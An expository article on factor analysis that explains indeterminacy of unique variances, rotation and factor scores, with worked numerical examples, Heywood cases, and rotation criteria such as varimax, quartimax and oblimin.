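# Factor indeterminacy and rotation in factor analysis

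## The common factor model and what it leaves open

Factor analysis is a statistical method for explaining why many measured variables tend to rise and fall together. It assumes that a few unobserved variables, the common factors, influence the measured ones, and it estimates the strength of those influences from the correlations. Psychologists invented it to study scores on mental tests, and researchers in many fields now use it to replace a long list of measurements with a short one. Different factors can account for the same data equally well, and since the 1920s psychologists and statisticians have disagreed about how much that matters, especially for general intelligence.

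### Spearman's table of correlations

The English psychologist Charles Spearman (1904), in *"General Intelligence," Objectively Determined and Measured*, collected examination results from a boys' preparatory school, tested how finely the boys could tell two musical tones apart, and obtained a ranking of their talent for music. He then worked out the correlation between every two of these six measures. A correlation is a number between −1 and 1: it equals 1 when two sets of scores rise together in perfect proportion and 0 when they have no linear relation at all. A table that holds the correlation of every variable with every other is a correlation matrix, and this was Spearman's:

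| | French | English | Mathematics | Pitch | Music |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classics | .83 | .78 | .70 | .66 | .63 |
| French | | .67 | .67 | .65 | .57 |
| English | | | .64 | .54 | .51 |
| Mathematics | | | | .45 | .51 |
| Pitch | | | | | .40 |

Every entry is positive, so boys who did well in one thing tended to do well in the others. The correlations also form what Spearman called a hierarchy. They fall or stay the same from left to right and from top to bottom, with one exception in the row for mathematics. Musical talent correlated only .40 with pitch discrimination, less than with any school subject, although one would expect it to go with a good ear.

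Spearman proposed that all branches of intellectual activity share "one fundamental function (or group of functions)", and that each branch also draws on something specific to itself. He declined to say what the shared function was, pointing out that physicists had measured electricity carefully without knowing its real nature.

### The model in symbols

The modern version of this idea allows any number of common factors. For a battery of p tests and m factors it reads

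x = Λξ + ε

Here x is the column of one person's p test scores, standardised to mean 0 and variance 1 across the population. The column ξ holds the person's values on the m common factors. Λ is a table with a row for each test and a column for each common factor. Its entries, called loadings, are the weights of the factors in each test score. The column ε holds the unique factors, one per test, which cover what the common factors do not, namely abilities specific to that test and measurement error.

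*Perspectives on Latent Factor Indeterminacy and Its Implications for Data Representation* (Peeters, 2026) lists the model's assumptions. The common factors have mean 0 and variance 1, and they may correlate with one another, with correlation matrix Φ. The unique factors have mean 0 and are independent of the common factors. In the ordinary form of the model they are also uncorrelated with one another, so their covariance matrix Ψ is diagonal, with the unique variances on the diagonal. Peeters also assumes that all these variables are normally distributed, though the derivation below needs only their means, variances and correlations. He treats the model as the simplest case of a generative neural network, a network that produces data from hidden variables, and for this reason the model's unsolved questions reappear in machine learning.

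The common factor model assumes that the unique factors do not correlate, and this is the sense in which common factors "explain" the correlations among test scores. Steiger (1994), in *Factor Analysis in the 1980's and the 1990's*, illustrates this with house fires. Across many fires, the number of fire trucks sent correlates with the damage done because both depend on the size of the fire, not because the trucks cause the damage. Once an analyst subtracts what fire size predicts, the remaining variation in trucks no longer correlates with the remaining variation in damage. A common factor is supposed to account for correlations among test scores in the same way, but unlike fire size, it has not been measured.

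The model's prediction for the correlation matrix, Σ, follows in one step. Write E for the average over the population and a prime for a table with its rows and columns exchanged. Then

Σ = E(xx′) = ΛE(ξξ′)Λ′ + ΛE(ξε′) + E(εξ′)Λ′ + E(εε′)

The two middle terms are zero because common and unique factors do not correlate. The first average is Φ and the last is Ψ, which leaves

Σ = ΛΦΛ′ + Ψ

In the model, two tests correlate only through the common factors. If the factors are uncorrelated, the correlation between two tests is the sum of the products of their loadings on each factor. Each test's variance, the 1 on the diagonal of the correlation matrix, is the sum of its communality, which is the part the common factors explain, and its unique variance.

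Steiger remarks that the early factor analysts found this equation almost magical. It lets a researcher check, without observing any explanatory variables, whether a small set of them could exist. The researcher looks for unique variances that give Σ − Ψ, the correlation matrix with communalities in place of the 1s on its diagonal, the structure that m factors would produce (rank m and no negative variances).

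The model trivially leaves the scale of each factor open, because an unobserved variable has no natural unit. Doubling every value of a factor and halving its loadings changes nothing observable. The convention that factors have variance 1 fixes the scale but not the sign, because multiplying a factor and its loadings by −1 leaves their products unchanged. This turns a factor of "ability" on which all tests load positively into a factor of "lack of ability" on which they all load negatively, and analysts pick the direction that is easier to read.

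### Four tests with one factor

Suppose four tests share a single common factor, with loadings of .8, .7, .6 and .5. Squaring a test's loading gives its communality, and the rest of its variance is unique.

| Test | Loading | Communality | Unique variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | .8 | .64 | .36 |
| 2 | .7 | .49 | .51 |
| 3 | .6 | .36 | .64 |
| 4 | .5 | .25 | .75 |

With one factor, the correlation between two tests is the product of their loadings. Tests 1 and 2 correlate .8 × .7 = .56, and the other five correlations are .48 (tests 1 and 3), .40 (1 and 4), .42 (2 and 3), .35 (2 and 4) and .30 (3 and 4).

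There are three ways to sort four tests into two pairs. Multiplying the two correlations in each case gives

r12 · r34 = .56 × .30 = .168
r13 · r24 = .48 × .35 = .168
r14 · r23 = .40 × .42 = .168

The products all equal .168 because each contains every loading exactly once (.8 × .7 × .6 × .5). The columns of the correlation matrix are also proportional. Test 1 correlates .48 and .40 with tests 3 and 4, and test 2 correlates .42 and .35 with them, so the ratio of test 1's correlation to test 2's is 8 to 7 in both cases. Tredoux (2025), in *A Gaggle of Gs*, describes Spearman's method as a search for columns that are multiples of each other when the diagonal is ignored. This proportionality is the exact form of the hierarchy in the 1904 table.

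Spearman (1927), in *The Abilities of Man*, turned the regularity into a criterion. For any four tests a, b, p and q he computed the tetrad difference

r_ap · r_bq − r_aq · r_bp

and asked whether it was zero. Whenever it is zero throughout a table of correlations, and only then, he argued, every score divides into two independent parts: a general factor g, which is the same for one person across all the tests, and a specific factor s, which differs from test to test. The criterion needs nothing except the correlations. If it holds, the loadings follow as well. In the example, r12 · r13 / r23 = .56 × .48 / .42 = .64, which is the square of the first test's loading, and the other two combinations that isolate test 1 give .64 too.

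The criterion can also fail when two tests share more than g. Spearman's example was a pair of tests, one asking people to cross out every letter a on a page and the other every e. These tasks are so alike that their correlation is higher than g alone would produce. If tests 3 and 4 in the example were of this kind and correlated .45 instead of .30, the first product would rise to .252 while the other two stayed at .168. Spearman called such extra links overlaps between specific factors, and later writers called them group factors.

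Real correlations never satisfy the equation exactly. For the four school subjects of 1904, the products are .531, .523 and .469. Spearman judged the regularity of the whole table to be far beyond chance, but the school sample had 33 boys, and at that size a correlation of .70 has a standard error of about .09. Sampling error could easily produce gaps of this size, but it also makes the near-agreement weak evidence for a single factor. In 1927 Spearman acknowledged that allowing for such errors had been the greatest trouble in developing the theory, and he gave a formula for the size of the tetrad differences expected by chance. As van der Ven and Gremmen note, analysts can now fit a one-factor model directly and compute how well it fits.

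Tetrad differences of exactly zero don't guarantee that a one-factor model fits, though Spearman's "whenever" suggests they do. Take correlations of .72, .60, .48, .30, .24 and .20, in the same order as before. All three products equal .144, yet the formula for the first test's communality gives .72 × .60 / .30 = 1.44, and a factor cannot account for 144% of a test's variance. The communalities must therefore also lie between 0 and 1. Zero tetrad differences also don't show that the factor is a single trait. Spearman's own example, which *Spearman's Plurality of Sub-factors* discusses, was ability and zeal. If zeal counted, say, half as much as ability in every test, the two would enter only as the fixed sum "ability plus half of zeal", and the correlations would look exactly like those of a single factor. Spearman's contemporary Godfrey Thomson went further and derived zero tetrad differences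 from a model of the mind with no unitary general factor, a dispute that belongs with the evidence on g.

### Factors and components

A common factor is easily confused with a component, which is a weighted sum of the measured variables. A component, such as the total score on a test battery, can be calculated exactly from the scores on those variables. Principal components analysis, the best-known method for constructing components, chooses the weights so that the sums capture as much of the variance as possible.

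In the four-test example, the unweighted total of the four scores is a component that correlates .81, .78, .73 and .68 with the tests, against factor loadings of .8, .7, .6 and .5. The component's correlations are higher because the total contains each test's own unique part, so every test is partly correlated with itself. By definition, subtracting what the factor predicts from the tests leaves remainders with a covariance of 0, but subtracting what the total predicts from tests 3 and 4 leaves a covariance of −.20. Steiger states the general rule that components are linear combinations of the tests, so their residuals cannot all be uncorrelated. He contrasts this with a common factor, which, except in degenerate cases, has a part that is not a combination of the tests. Spearman's textbook illustration of 1927 is a degenerate case. He invented correlations for five tests, and they imply a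 loading of exactly 1 for one of them, a test of finding opposites, which would make that test identical with g.

Researchers have long disagreed about which of the two to use. The case for factors is strongest where the assumed process is physically plausible. For instance, each electrode on the scalp may pick up a few sources in the brain plus its own electrical noise, which is the process the factor model describes. Factor loadings can also stay the same when the battery changes. Dropping test 4 from the example leaves the remaining loadings at .8, .7 and .6, but changes the correlations with the total score to .84, .81 and .78.

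Steiger, who leans towards components, answers that the argument from stability assumes its conclusion, since the stability holds only if the tests added or removed fit the same factors, and he expects that almost never to happen with real batteries. He adds that anything we can learn from the data about a person's standing on a factor is a weighted sum of the scores, which is a component. He also cites comparisons by Wayne Velicer and coworkers, who usually found no substantial difference between the two kinds of solution. That is probably fair for long batteries of good tests, but with four tests, the gap between .68 and .5 for the weakest one is not small. The choice also matters for the questions that follow, because a factor's values remain in doubt, whereas a component's values are fixed once an analyst has chosen the weights.

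### Three open questions

Steiger complains that textbooks by supporters of the factor model usually leave out at least one of its indeterminacies or describe it in misleading clichés. He sets out three, in an order in which each arises even after the one before it has an answer:

1. Unique variances: for a given number of factors, more than one set of unique variances may reproduce the same correlations, which always happens with one factor and only two tests.
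2. Rotation: with the unique variances settled, two or more common factors still allow infinitely many tables of loadings that fit equally well, and the analyst has to choose among them on other grounds.
3. Scores: with the unique variances and the loadings both settled, infinitely many different sets of factor scores still satisfy the model, as the American statistician Edwin Wilson found when he reviewed Spearman's 1927 book.

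In the four-test example, the correlations determine the communalities, which settles the first question. The second question does not arise, because with a single factor the only thing left to choose is its sign, but the third remains open.

Testing more people does not help with any of this. The example already uses exact population correlations, so it has no sampling error to reduce. A larger sample brings an estimate of Σ closer to the true Σ, but it cannot distinguish between solutions that reproduce the true Σ equally well. The factor scores also remain undetermined, because each new person adds four test scores and five unknown values, one for the common factor and four for the unique factors. In general, each person has p observed variables and p + m unobserved ones, and Peeters shows that this shortfall persists at any sample size.

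## Fixing the number of factors and the unique variances

An analyst must choose the number of common factors before estimating anything, because the unique variances depend on that number. Whether the correlations then determine the unique variances depends on how many tests there are and which factors the tests measure.

### Two, three and four tests

Take two tests that correlate .48 and share one factor. The model requires only that their loadings multiply to .48, and many pairs do:

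| Loading of test 1 | Loading of test 2 | Unique variance of test 1 | Unique variance of test 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| .8 | .6 | .36 | .64 |
| .6 | .8 | .64 | .36 |
| .96 | .5 | .08 | .75 |

Test 1 can have any loading from .48 to 1, so the factor may explain anything from 23% to 100% of its variance.

A third test removes this freedom. With one factor, r12 · r13 equals λ1² · λ2 · λ3, and r23 equals λ2 · λ3, so dividing one by the other leaves

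λ1² = r12 · r13 / r23

This formula gave .64 for the first test of the four-test example. The corresponding formulas give .49 for the second test and .36 for the third, so the first three tests are enough to find their own loadings of .8, .7 and .6. Anderson and Rubin (1956) proved in *Statistical Inference in Factor Analysis* that with one factor, the correlations determine the unique variances if and only if at least three tests have nonzero loadings.

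Three tests determine the loadings but provide almost no check on the model, since three loadings can nearly always be found to match three correlations. Thomson (1951) headed a section of *The Factorial Analysis of Human Ability* "Any three tests define a 'g'", which is only a slight exaggeration, because the formula for a communality sometimes gives a value above 1 or below 0. A fourth test provides a check, because four loadings must then match six correlations. This leaves only two conditions to test, the independent tetrad conditions, which together require Spearman's three products to be equal.

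### Counting equations

The same bookkeeping works for any number of factors. With p tests and m uncorrelated factors, the correlation matrix supplies p(p + 1)/2 equations, including the variances on the diagonal. The unknowns are p unique variances and pm loadings, but m(m − 1)/2 of the loadings are free because of rotation, so the equations do not have to fix them. Subtracting the unknowns from the equations leaves

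[(p − m)² − (p + m)] / 2

and the counting rule says that this should not be negative, or (p − m)² ≥ p + m. The largest number of factors that satisfies it is known as the Ledermann bound.

| Tests | Most factors the rule allows |
|---|---|
| 3 or 4 | 1 |
| 5 | 2 |
| 6 or 7 | 3 |
| 8 | 4 |
| 10 | 6 |
| 15 | 10 |

Anderson and Rubin call the rule rough. The equations may not be independent, and even when they have a solution, it may contain imaginary loadings or negative variances.

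A battery can also pass the count easily and still leave some unique variances undetermined. In the earlier example of two tests that are too alike, tests 3 and 4 correlated .45 instead of .30, so a second factor has to account for the extra .15. Its loadings on the two tests could be .5 and .3, which gives test 3 a unique variance of .39, or .3 and .5, which gives it .55. With four tests and two factors the count is −1, so this indeterminacy is expected. Adding three tests that measure only the first factor raises the count to 8, but the .15 can be split as freely as before because none of the new tests loads on the second factor.

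### Conditions on the loadings

Anderson and Rubin therefore put their conditions on the loadings. The correlations determine every unique variance if, after any one test is removed from the battery, the remaining tests still contain two separate groups of m tests that each distinguish all m factors (each group's m × m table of loadings has rank m).

The proof generalises the three-test formula. Σ − Ψ has rank m, so any square block of it with m + 1 rows has determinant zero. One such block has the deleted test and one group as its rows, and the deleted test and the other group as its columns. Every entry except the deleted test's communality is an observed correlation, so setting the determinant to zero gives the communality. With one factor, the block is 2 × 2 and the result is r12 · r13 / r23 again.

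The seven-test battery fails this condition. Without test 3, only test 4 measures the second factor, and it can't be in both groups. Anderson and Rubin also showed that for one or two factors their condition is necessary as well as sufficient. For any number of factors, each must have at least three nonzero loadings under every possible rotation. *When it counts* (2023) extends the count to at least three tests for every factor, five for every pair, seven for every three and so on. If the zeros in the table of loadings form a kind of staircase, meeting these counts is enough to fix the unique variances, apart from exceptional values of the loadings.

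The deletion condition needs at least 2m + 1 tests. Six tests with three factors satisfy the counting rule exactly but fall one test short of this condition. Edwin Wilson and Jane Worcester studied this case in 1939, and later accounts of what they found differ. Anderson and Rubin cite them for an example with exactly one solution. *Matching Criterion for Identifiability in Sparse Factor Analysis* (Sturma, Kranzlmüller and colleagues, 2025) credits them with noting that there are generally two. Both accounts may be right, since a particular battery can be an exception.

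It is easy to construct a battery with two solutions. Let the correlations be

| | Test 2 | Test 3 | Test 4 | Test 5 | Test 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test 1 | .16 | .16 | .41 | .20 | .20 |
| Test 2 | | .16 | .20 | .41 | .20 |
| Test 3 | | | .20 | .20 | .41 |
| Test 4 | | | | .16 | .16 |
| Test 5 | | | | | .16 |

Fewer than three factors won't fit this table. Three factors reproduce it exactly if tests 1 to 3 have communalities of .895 and tests 4 to 6 have communalities of .22, or if the two values are swapped. In the first solution, tests 1 to 3 are nearly pure measures of the common factors, while in the second, most of their variance is specific to them.

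With one more test, the unique variances are almost always determined. In 1994 Steiger could report only that, for p tests and m factors, they are "almost certainly" determined when (p − m)² exceeds p + m, and he complained of incorrect theorems in the literature. Bekker and ten Berge proved in 1997 that this holds for almost all loadings, meaning that loadings drawn at random would fail with probability zero. When the two quantities are equal, as with six tests and three factors, the question is still open in general.

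A result that holds for almost all loadings can still fail for the tables with many zeros that analysts look for, as it did for the seven-test battery. Sturma and colleagues listed the possible patterns of zero and nonzero loadings for up to seven tests and three uncorrelated factors, keeping only those whose factors can be ordered so that each influences some test that no later factor does. Of the 562 patterns, only 174 determine the unique variances and the loadings (up to sign) for almost all values of the nonzero loadings. The other 388 include every pattern in which a factor influences only one or two tests. Of the 174, 150 meet Anderson and Rubin's condition and 172 meet the criterion that Sturma and colleagues propose.

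### Heywood cases

Sometimes the best-fitting solution gives a test a unique variance of zero or less. Factor analysts call this a Heywood case, after Heywood's 1931 paper. A variance cannot be negative, and a unique variance of zero would mean that the common factors explain all of a test's variance, including measurement error. With a single factor, the test would be the factor, and everyone's factor score would be known.

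Sampling error alone can produce a Heywood case. Let three tests have true loadings of .9, .5 and .4, so that their true correlations are .45, .36 and .20. In a sample of 100 people, the standard error of the last correlation is about .10. If its sample value is .15 and the other two correlations equal their true values, the first test's estimated communality is .45 × .36 / .15 = 1.08, and its estimated unique variance is −.08. A Heywood case can also mean that the model is wrong, as with the earlier table of correlations that satisfied every tetrad condition but required a communality of 1.44.

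Fitting too many factors is a third cause. In the four-test example, one factor fits perfectly, but an analyst may fit two. The second can have a loading of .6 on test 4 and zero on the rest, which lowers that test's unique variance from .75 to .39 without changing any correlation. Any loading up to .87 fits equally well, and at .87 the unique variance reaches zero. With sample data, a little noise can push the estimate to that limit. Peeters therefore assumes that the number of factors is both known and minimal.

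Rotation can turn the surplus factor's loadings of 0, 0, 0 and .6 into .48, .42, .36 and .78, and an analyst could then mistake the factor for a second ability that all four tests require.

Researchers often patch a Heywood case instead of treating it as a warning. *Exploratory Factor Analyses of the French WISC-V (WISC-VFR) for Five Age Groups*, a study of an intelligence test for children, reports one among 181 children aged 12 and 13. The researchers had found three factors and were extracting a general factor from the correlations among them. This kind of estimation starts with guessed communalities, extracts a factor, recomputes the communalities and repeats until they settle. The researchers stopped it after two rounds, and the general factor then accounted for 64.0% of the common variance, a figure that must depend partly on where they stopped. Bayesian methods have a similar difficulty.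 *On the identifiability of Bayesian factor analytic models* (2020) notes that the probability distribution for a unique variance frequently has a separate peak near zero, and that an analyst can choose prior assumptions that keep the variance away from zero. The output then looks better behaved because of those assumptions.

### Choosing the number in practice

The oldest convenient rules use eigenvalues, which for a correlation matrix are the variances of its principal components. A common rule keeps as many factors as there are eigenvalues above 1. In the four-test example, the eigenvalues are 2.27 and three values below .75, so the rule keeps one factor. Applied to the population correlation matrix, the rule can give too few factors but never too many. In samples it often gives too many, because chance correlations push some eigenvalues above 1 even when the variables are unrelated. For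 two tests the eigenvalues are 1 + |r| and 1 − |r|, so the larger one exceeds 1 in every sample where the correlation isn't exactly zero.

John Horn's parallel analysis corrects for this. It generates many sets of random, uncorrelated data with the same numbers of people and variables as the real data, and keeps a factor only if its eigenvalue is larger than chance usually produces. For two unrelated tests and 100 people, the larger eigenvalue averages about 1.08 and exceeds 1.20 in one sample in twenty, so 1.20 is a more sensible threshold than 1.

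The alternative is to test the fit of the model. As Steiger explains, maximum likelihood estimation minimises a measure F of the discrepancy between the observed correlations and those the model implies. If m factors fit the population perfectly and the scores are normally distributed, then (N − 1)F, for N people, follows a chi-square distribution in large samples. Its degrees of freedom are the number left over in the counting rule. Analysts usually add factors until the test no longer rejects the model. With 12 degrees of freedom, the test rejects at the 5% level when chi-square exceeds about 21. A discrepancy of .02 gives a chi-square of about 10 for 500 people but about 100 for 5,000. The number of factors needed to pass the test therefore tends to grow with the sample.

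Passing the chi-square test doesn't establish the number of factors either. *Multifactorial structure of cognitive assessment tests in the UK Biobank* reports a chi-square of 15.14 with 12 degrees of freedom (p = .234) for three factors, and concludes that three are adequate. The third factor has only one notable loading, .973 on a trail-making test. A factor that only one test measures doesn't explain any correlation between tests, and it fails Anderson and Rubin's three-test requirement. It resembles the surplus factor in the four-test example, with one test's unique variance counted as common.

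Methods for choosing the number of factors often disagree. *Measuring Individual Differences in Decision Biases* found two factors using parallel analysis, but three using either the eigenvalues or the Very Simple Structure criterion, which favours solutions in which each variable depends on few factors. The paper kept three because they explained the most variance, but this is a weak reason, since adding a factor nearly always increases the variance explained.

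In *Assessing Work Functioning in Patients with Persistent Low Back Pain*, a study of a questionnaire, the eigenvalues (14.4, 2.97 and 1.23) suggested three factors and parallel analysis suggested five. The researchers tried five, four and three, and kept three as the easiest to interpret. The three factors explained 59% of the variance and the five only 53%, which should not happen with the same items and method, so the set of items had probably changed between the two analyses. Interpretability is a reasonable consideration, but it allows the theory behind the questionnaire to influence the number of factors, which will later be cited in support of that theory.

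All these methods also work from a single table of correlations, so they can't show whether a correlation comes from a shared factor or from one ability influencing another.

### How one factor changes the others

Choosing the wrong number of factors affects the whole solution. For example, six tests might fall into two groups of three, where each group measures its own factor with loadings of .8 and the two factors correlate .5. Tests in the same group then correlate .64, and tests in different groups .32. If an analyst allows only one factor, the best least-squares fit gives all six tests a loading of about .67, and their unique variances rise from .36 to .55. Nothing in these loadings shows that there were two factors. The misfit appears in the residuals, because the one-factor model predicts a correlation of .45 for every pair.

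*Revisiting the Factor Structure of the German WISC-V for Clinical Interpretability* shows the same thing in real data from 823 people who took the ten main subtests of the German edition. With four factors, perceptual reasoning and working memory were separate. With three, they merged into a factor that the researchers named "performance". With two, only processing speed stayed distinct, and the other eight subtests loaded on one factor, labelled general intelligence. The researchers rejected the two- and three-factor solutions because they had too few factors and mixed constructs that are separate in theory. That judgement relies on the theory as well as on the correlations, and a researcher who expected a broad general factor could have considered the two-factor solution a success.

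## Choosing a rotation

If there are two or more factors, an analyst who has settled their number and the unique variances still has to choose among the many tables of loadings that reproduce Σ − Ψ equally well.

### The algebra of rotation

Uncorrelated factors are the simplest case, because Σ − Ψ then equals ΛΛ′. Let T be an orthogonal matrix, meaning a square table with TT′ = I, where I has 1s on its diagonal and 0s elsewhere. Multiplying the loadings by T gives a different table, ΛT, but

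(ΛT)(ΛT)′ = ΛTT′Λ′ = ΛΛ′

so the model predicts the same correlations as before. Even the individual scores stay the same. Since Λξ = (ΛT)(T′ξ), the new loadings and the new factors T′ξ together give each person exactly the old test scores, and the new factors still have variance 1 and correlations of 0. With two factors, T turns a pair of perpendicular axes through some angle (and may reverse one of them), hence the word rotation.

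There is more freedom if the factors may correlate. T can then be any invertible matrix that leaves the new factors, T⁻¹ξ, with variance 1. Their correlation matrix is T⁻¹Φ(T⁻¹)′, and

(ΛT)[T⁻¹Φ(T⁻¹)′](ΛT)′ = ΛΦΛ′

T has m² entries, and fixing the m factor variances leaves m² − m of them free. Peeters therefore requires at least that many restrictions on the loadings and factor correlations before he considers the rotation determined. Making the factors uncorrelated provides half of these restrictions.

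### Six tests and three solutions

Suppose tests 1 to 3 load .7 and .3 on two uncorrelated factors, and tests 4 to 6 load .3 and .7. Two tests from the same set correlate .7² + .3² = .58, and two from different sets correlate 2 × .7 × .3 = .42. Every test has a communality of .58.

We can replace the two factors with their sum and difference, each divided by √2 to keep the variance at 1. Every test then loads (.7 + .3)/√2 = .707 on the sum. On the difference, tests 1 to 3 load .283 and tests 4 to 6 load −.283. The correlations are still .707² + .283² = .58 within a set and .707² − .283² = .42 across sets.

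Correlated factors give a third solution. The analyst aligns one factor with tests 1 to 3 by adding .919 times the first original factor to .394 times the second. These weights are .7 and .3, rescaled to give the new factor a variance of 1. The other factor is aligned with tests 4 to 6 by swapping the two weights. The new factors correlate 2 × .919 × .394 = .724. Each test loads .762 on its own factor and 0 on the other, so two tests correlate .762² = .58 if they share a factor and .762² × .724 = .42 if they don't.

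| | Uncorrelated groups | General factor and contrast | Correlated groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loadings of tests 1–3 | .7 and .3 | .707 and .283 | .762 and 0 |
| Loadings of tests 4–6 | .3 and .7 | .707 and −.283 | 0 and .762 |
| Correlation between factors | 0 | 0 | .724 |

If tests 1 to 3 were verbal and tests 4 to 6 spatial, these solutions would suggest quite different accounts of the abilities behind the scores. With uncorrelated groups, there are two independent abilities and every test uses both. With a general factor, there is one ability that all the tests need equally, plus a tendency to do better with words than with shapes, or the reverse. With correlated groups, each test needs one ability, and people who are strong in one tend to be strong in the other.

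When factors correlate, a test's loading on a factor is no longer its correlation with that factor. In the correlated-groups solution, test 1 has a loading of 0 on the second factor but still correlates .762 × .724 = .55 with it, because the factor that test 1 does load on correlates with the second. Thurstone (1941), in *Factorial Studies of Intelligence*, compared this with height and weight, noting that any good measure of weight must correlate with height as long as heavy people tend to be tall.

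### Thurstone's simple structure

The American psychologist Louis Leon Thurstone extended Spearman's method to several factors and faced this freedom from the start. In *The Vectors of Mind* (1934), he pictured tests as arrows or points in a space with one dimension per factor, where the angle between two tests reflects their correlation. The axes can point in any direction without changing these angles. In the six-test example, the tests form two clusters 43.6 degrees apart (cosine .724).

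Thurstone therefore trusted clusters more than axes. In nine tests from W. P. Alexander of Glasgow, he found a cluster of verbal tests and a cluster of performance tests, such as mazes and picture puzzles, separated by less than a right angle. William Brown had used twenty other tests to support Spearman's theory, and Thurstone found two clusters in those too, one perceptual and one verbal. Brown had taken the perceptual cluster as g and attributed the remainder to verbal ability. Thurstone thought it would be just as logical to call the verbal cluster general and treat the perceptual remainder as special. Either cluster in the six-test example can likewise be treated as general. If one axis runs straight through tests 1 to 3, they load .762 on it and 0 on the other axis, while tests 4 to 6 load .551 and .525. Running the axis through tests 4 to 6 instead swaps the loadings of the two groups.

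He also disliked negative loadings, since it is hard to say what a negative ability would be. In 1934 he hoped to run uncorrelated axes along the edges of the space that the tests occupy, where all loadings would be positive, and expected these axes to match independent genetic elements. He later relied on a more general principle, simple structure. Fukasaku, Yamamoto and colleagues (2025), in *Algebraic Approach for Orthomax Rotations*, list the five rules he had arrived at by 1947, which for m factors are:

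1. Each test has at least one loading of zero.
2. Each factor has at least m loadings of zero.
3. For every pair of factors, several tests load on one and not on the other.
4. With four or more factors, every pair of factors has several tests that load on neither.
5. For every pair of factors, only a few tests load on both.

The algebra explains the second rule. The column of T that defines a factor has m entries, and fixing the factor's scale uses up one, so an analyst can nearly always place m − 1 zeros in any column of loadings by rotation alone. An mth zero might not have been possible with different data. The correlated-groups solution has three zeros per factor, where rotation could have guaranteed only one.

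According to *Development and Validation of a Scale for Measuring Instructors' Attitudes* (2010), Thurstone expected the solution with the best simple structure to be the easiest to interpret, the most psychologically meaningful and the most replicable. The argument is plausible for mental tests if the mind has many abilities and each task uses only a few of them, but it is much weaker as a general rule. Steiger asks why anyone should expect simple structure in many systems of variables. Ertel (2013) goes further in *Factor analysis*, arguing that the principle was wrong from the beginning.

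Test construction can also produce simple structure. For his 1941 battery, Thurstone started with sixty tests and picked the three best for each of seven factors, taking into account how heavily they loaded on it. When 437 other Chicago schoolchildren took the 21 tests, very few tests had a loading of .20 or more outside their intended factor. This replication is some evidence for the groupings, but he had chosen the tests partly for how cleanly they fit the factors. He also recommended improving tests by removing whatever made them load on a second factor.

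### Criteria a computer can maximise

Turning the five rules into a procedure requires a number that measures simplicity. The oldest measures use fourth powers, because a large loading and a small one have a larger sum of fourth powers than two medium loadings with the same communality. Write λ_ij for the loading of test i on factor j. For uncorrelated factors, quartimax chooses the rotation that maximises

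Σ_i Σ_j λ_ij⁴

and varimax, which Henry Kaiser published in 1958, maximises

Σ_j [ Σ_i λ_ij⁴ − (1/p)(Σ_i λ_ij²)² ]

For each factor, the bracket is p times the variance of the squared loadings in its column, so varimax favors factors with some large loadings and some small ones. Quartimax instead simplifies the description of each test.

In the six-test example, the quartimax sum is 6 × (.7⁴ + .3⁴) = 1.489 for the uncorrelated group factors and 6 × (.707⁴ + .283⁴) = 1.538 for the general factor and contrast, so quartimax picks the general factor and contrast. For varimax, the squared loadings on the group factors add up to 1.74 in each column, and the criterion is 1.489 − (1.74² + 1.74²)/6 = .480. With the general factor and contrast, the squared loadings within each column are all equal, so their variance is zero and the criterion is 0. Varimax therefore picks the group factors. No rotation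 angle gives a quartimax value above 1.538 or a varimax value above .480.

Varimax always breaks up an even general factor like this one, however strong it is. Quartimax keeps it here, but only narrowly. Lowering the secondary loadings from .3 to .28 would reduce the correlation between the sets from .42 to .39, and quartimax would then produce the group factors too. With 200 people, the standard error of such a correlation is about .06, so the quartimax result would vary from sample to sample.

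Fukasaku and colleagues explain why the criteria can give different rotations. An orthogonal rotation can give every test a single nonzero loading only if the tests fall into clusters with proportional loadings, there are no more clusters than factors, and the clusters are at right angles to each other. When such a rotation exists, quartimax, varimax and every criterion between them produce it. In the example the clusters are 43.6 degrees apart, so the analyst must either accept some tests with more than one nonzero loading or let the factors correlate.

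A common criterion for correlated factors is direct oblimin, which minimises

Σ_{j<k} [ Σ_i λ_ij² λ_ik² − (γ/p)(Σ_i λ_ij²)(Σ_i λ_ik²) ]

where the analyst sets γ, often to 0. The sum then counts only tests that load on two factors at once. It is .265 for the uncorrelated groups, .24 for the general factor and contrast, and exactly 0 for the correlated groups, which oblimin therefore selects. If the factors must stay uncorrelated, minimising this sum is the same as maximising the quartimax sum, because each test's squared loadings have to add up to its communality.

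Promax reaches a similar result by a shortcut. It starts from the varimax solution and raises each loading to a power, usually the fourth, keeping its sign. This turns .7 and .3 into .24 and .008, so the small loading shrinks from 43% of the large one to 3%. Promax then finds the oblique rotation whose loadings best match this exaggerated pattern, apart from scale. In the example, it gives loadings of .744 and .025 and a factor correlation of .69, which is nearly the correlated-groups solution.

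The best rotation can be difficult to find. *Principal Component Analysis versus Factor Analysis* (2021) describes Kaiser's procedure, which scales each test's loadings to unit length, then turns one pair of axes at a time and skips any turn that doesn't raise the criterion. This kind of search can stop at a solution that is better than nearby ones but not the best overall. *Varimax rotation based on gradient projection* (2018) found that varimax needs between 10 and more than 500 random starting points for optimal performance.

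Fukasaku and colleagues avoided the search by solving the equations exactly, and their results are more reassuring. Most of their simulated problems had a single maximum, and a standard program with its default settings came close to it. But these problems had only nine tests and three factors, and I expect larger batteries to cause more trouble. They also found that quartimax produced more near-zero loadings than varimax, despite varimax's popularity. Some solutions at other stationary points of the criterion had more near-zero loadings than the solution at its maximum, so a criterion only approximates the simplicity an analyst wants.

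### Imposing the zeros in advance

An analyst who already has a theory about the tests can use target rotation, also called Procrustes rotation, instead of a general criterion. The analyst writes down the loadings the theory predicts and rotates the solution as close to them as possible. Reaching the target is weak support for the theory. In the six-test example, an analyst who believes in one general ability and another who believes in two correlated abilities could each set their own target, and both would match it exactly.

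Confirmatory factor analysis imposes stronger restrictions. Steiger credits Karl Jöreskog with the general method, published in 1969, in which the analyst fixes some loadings, usually at zero, before estimating the rest by maximum likelihood. Two correlated factors need two restrictions to determine the rotation. Fixing six loadings at zero, one for each test in the example, adds four more restrictions, which the data can contradict. The zeros imply that tests 4 to 6 correlate .724 times as strongly with tests 1 to 3 as with one another. If test 6 correlated .50 with tests 1 to 3 instead of .42, it would need a loading of .22 on their factor, and the model with the zero would no longer fit.

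Passing this test shows that a rotation with those zeros exists, but it does not rule out the other two solutions, which fit just as well. If the six scores really came from two independent abilities with loadings of .7 and .3, the confirmatory model would still fit perfectly, but it would estimate a correlation of .724 between the abilities. This is because fixing the secondary loadings at zero turns them into a correlation between factors. Choosing a rotation from the data requires extra assumptions, such as factors that are not normally distributed.

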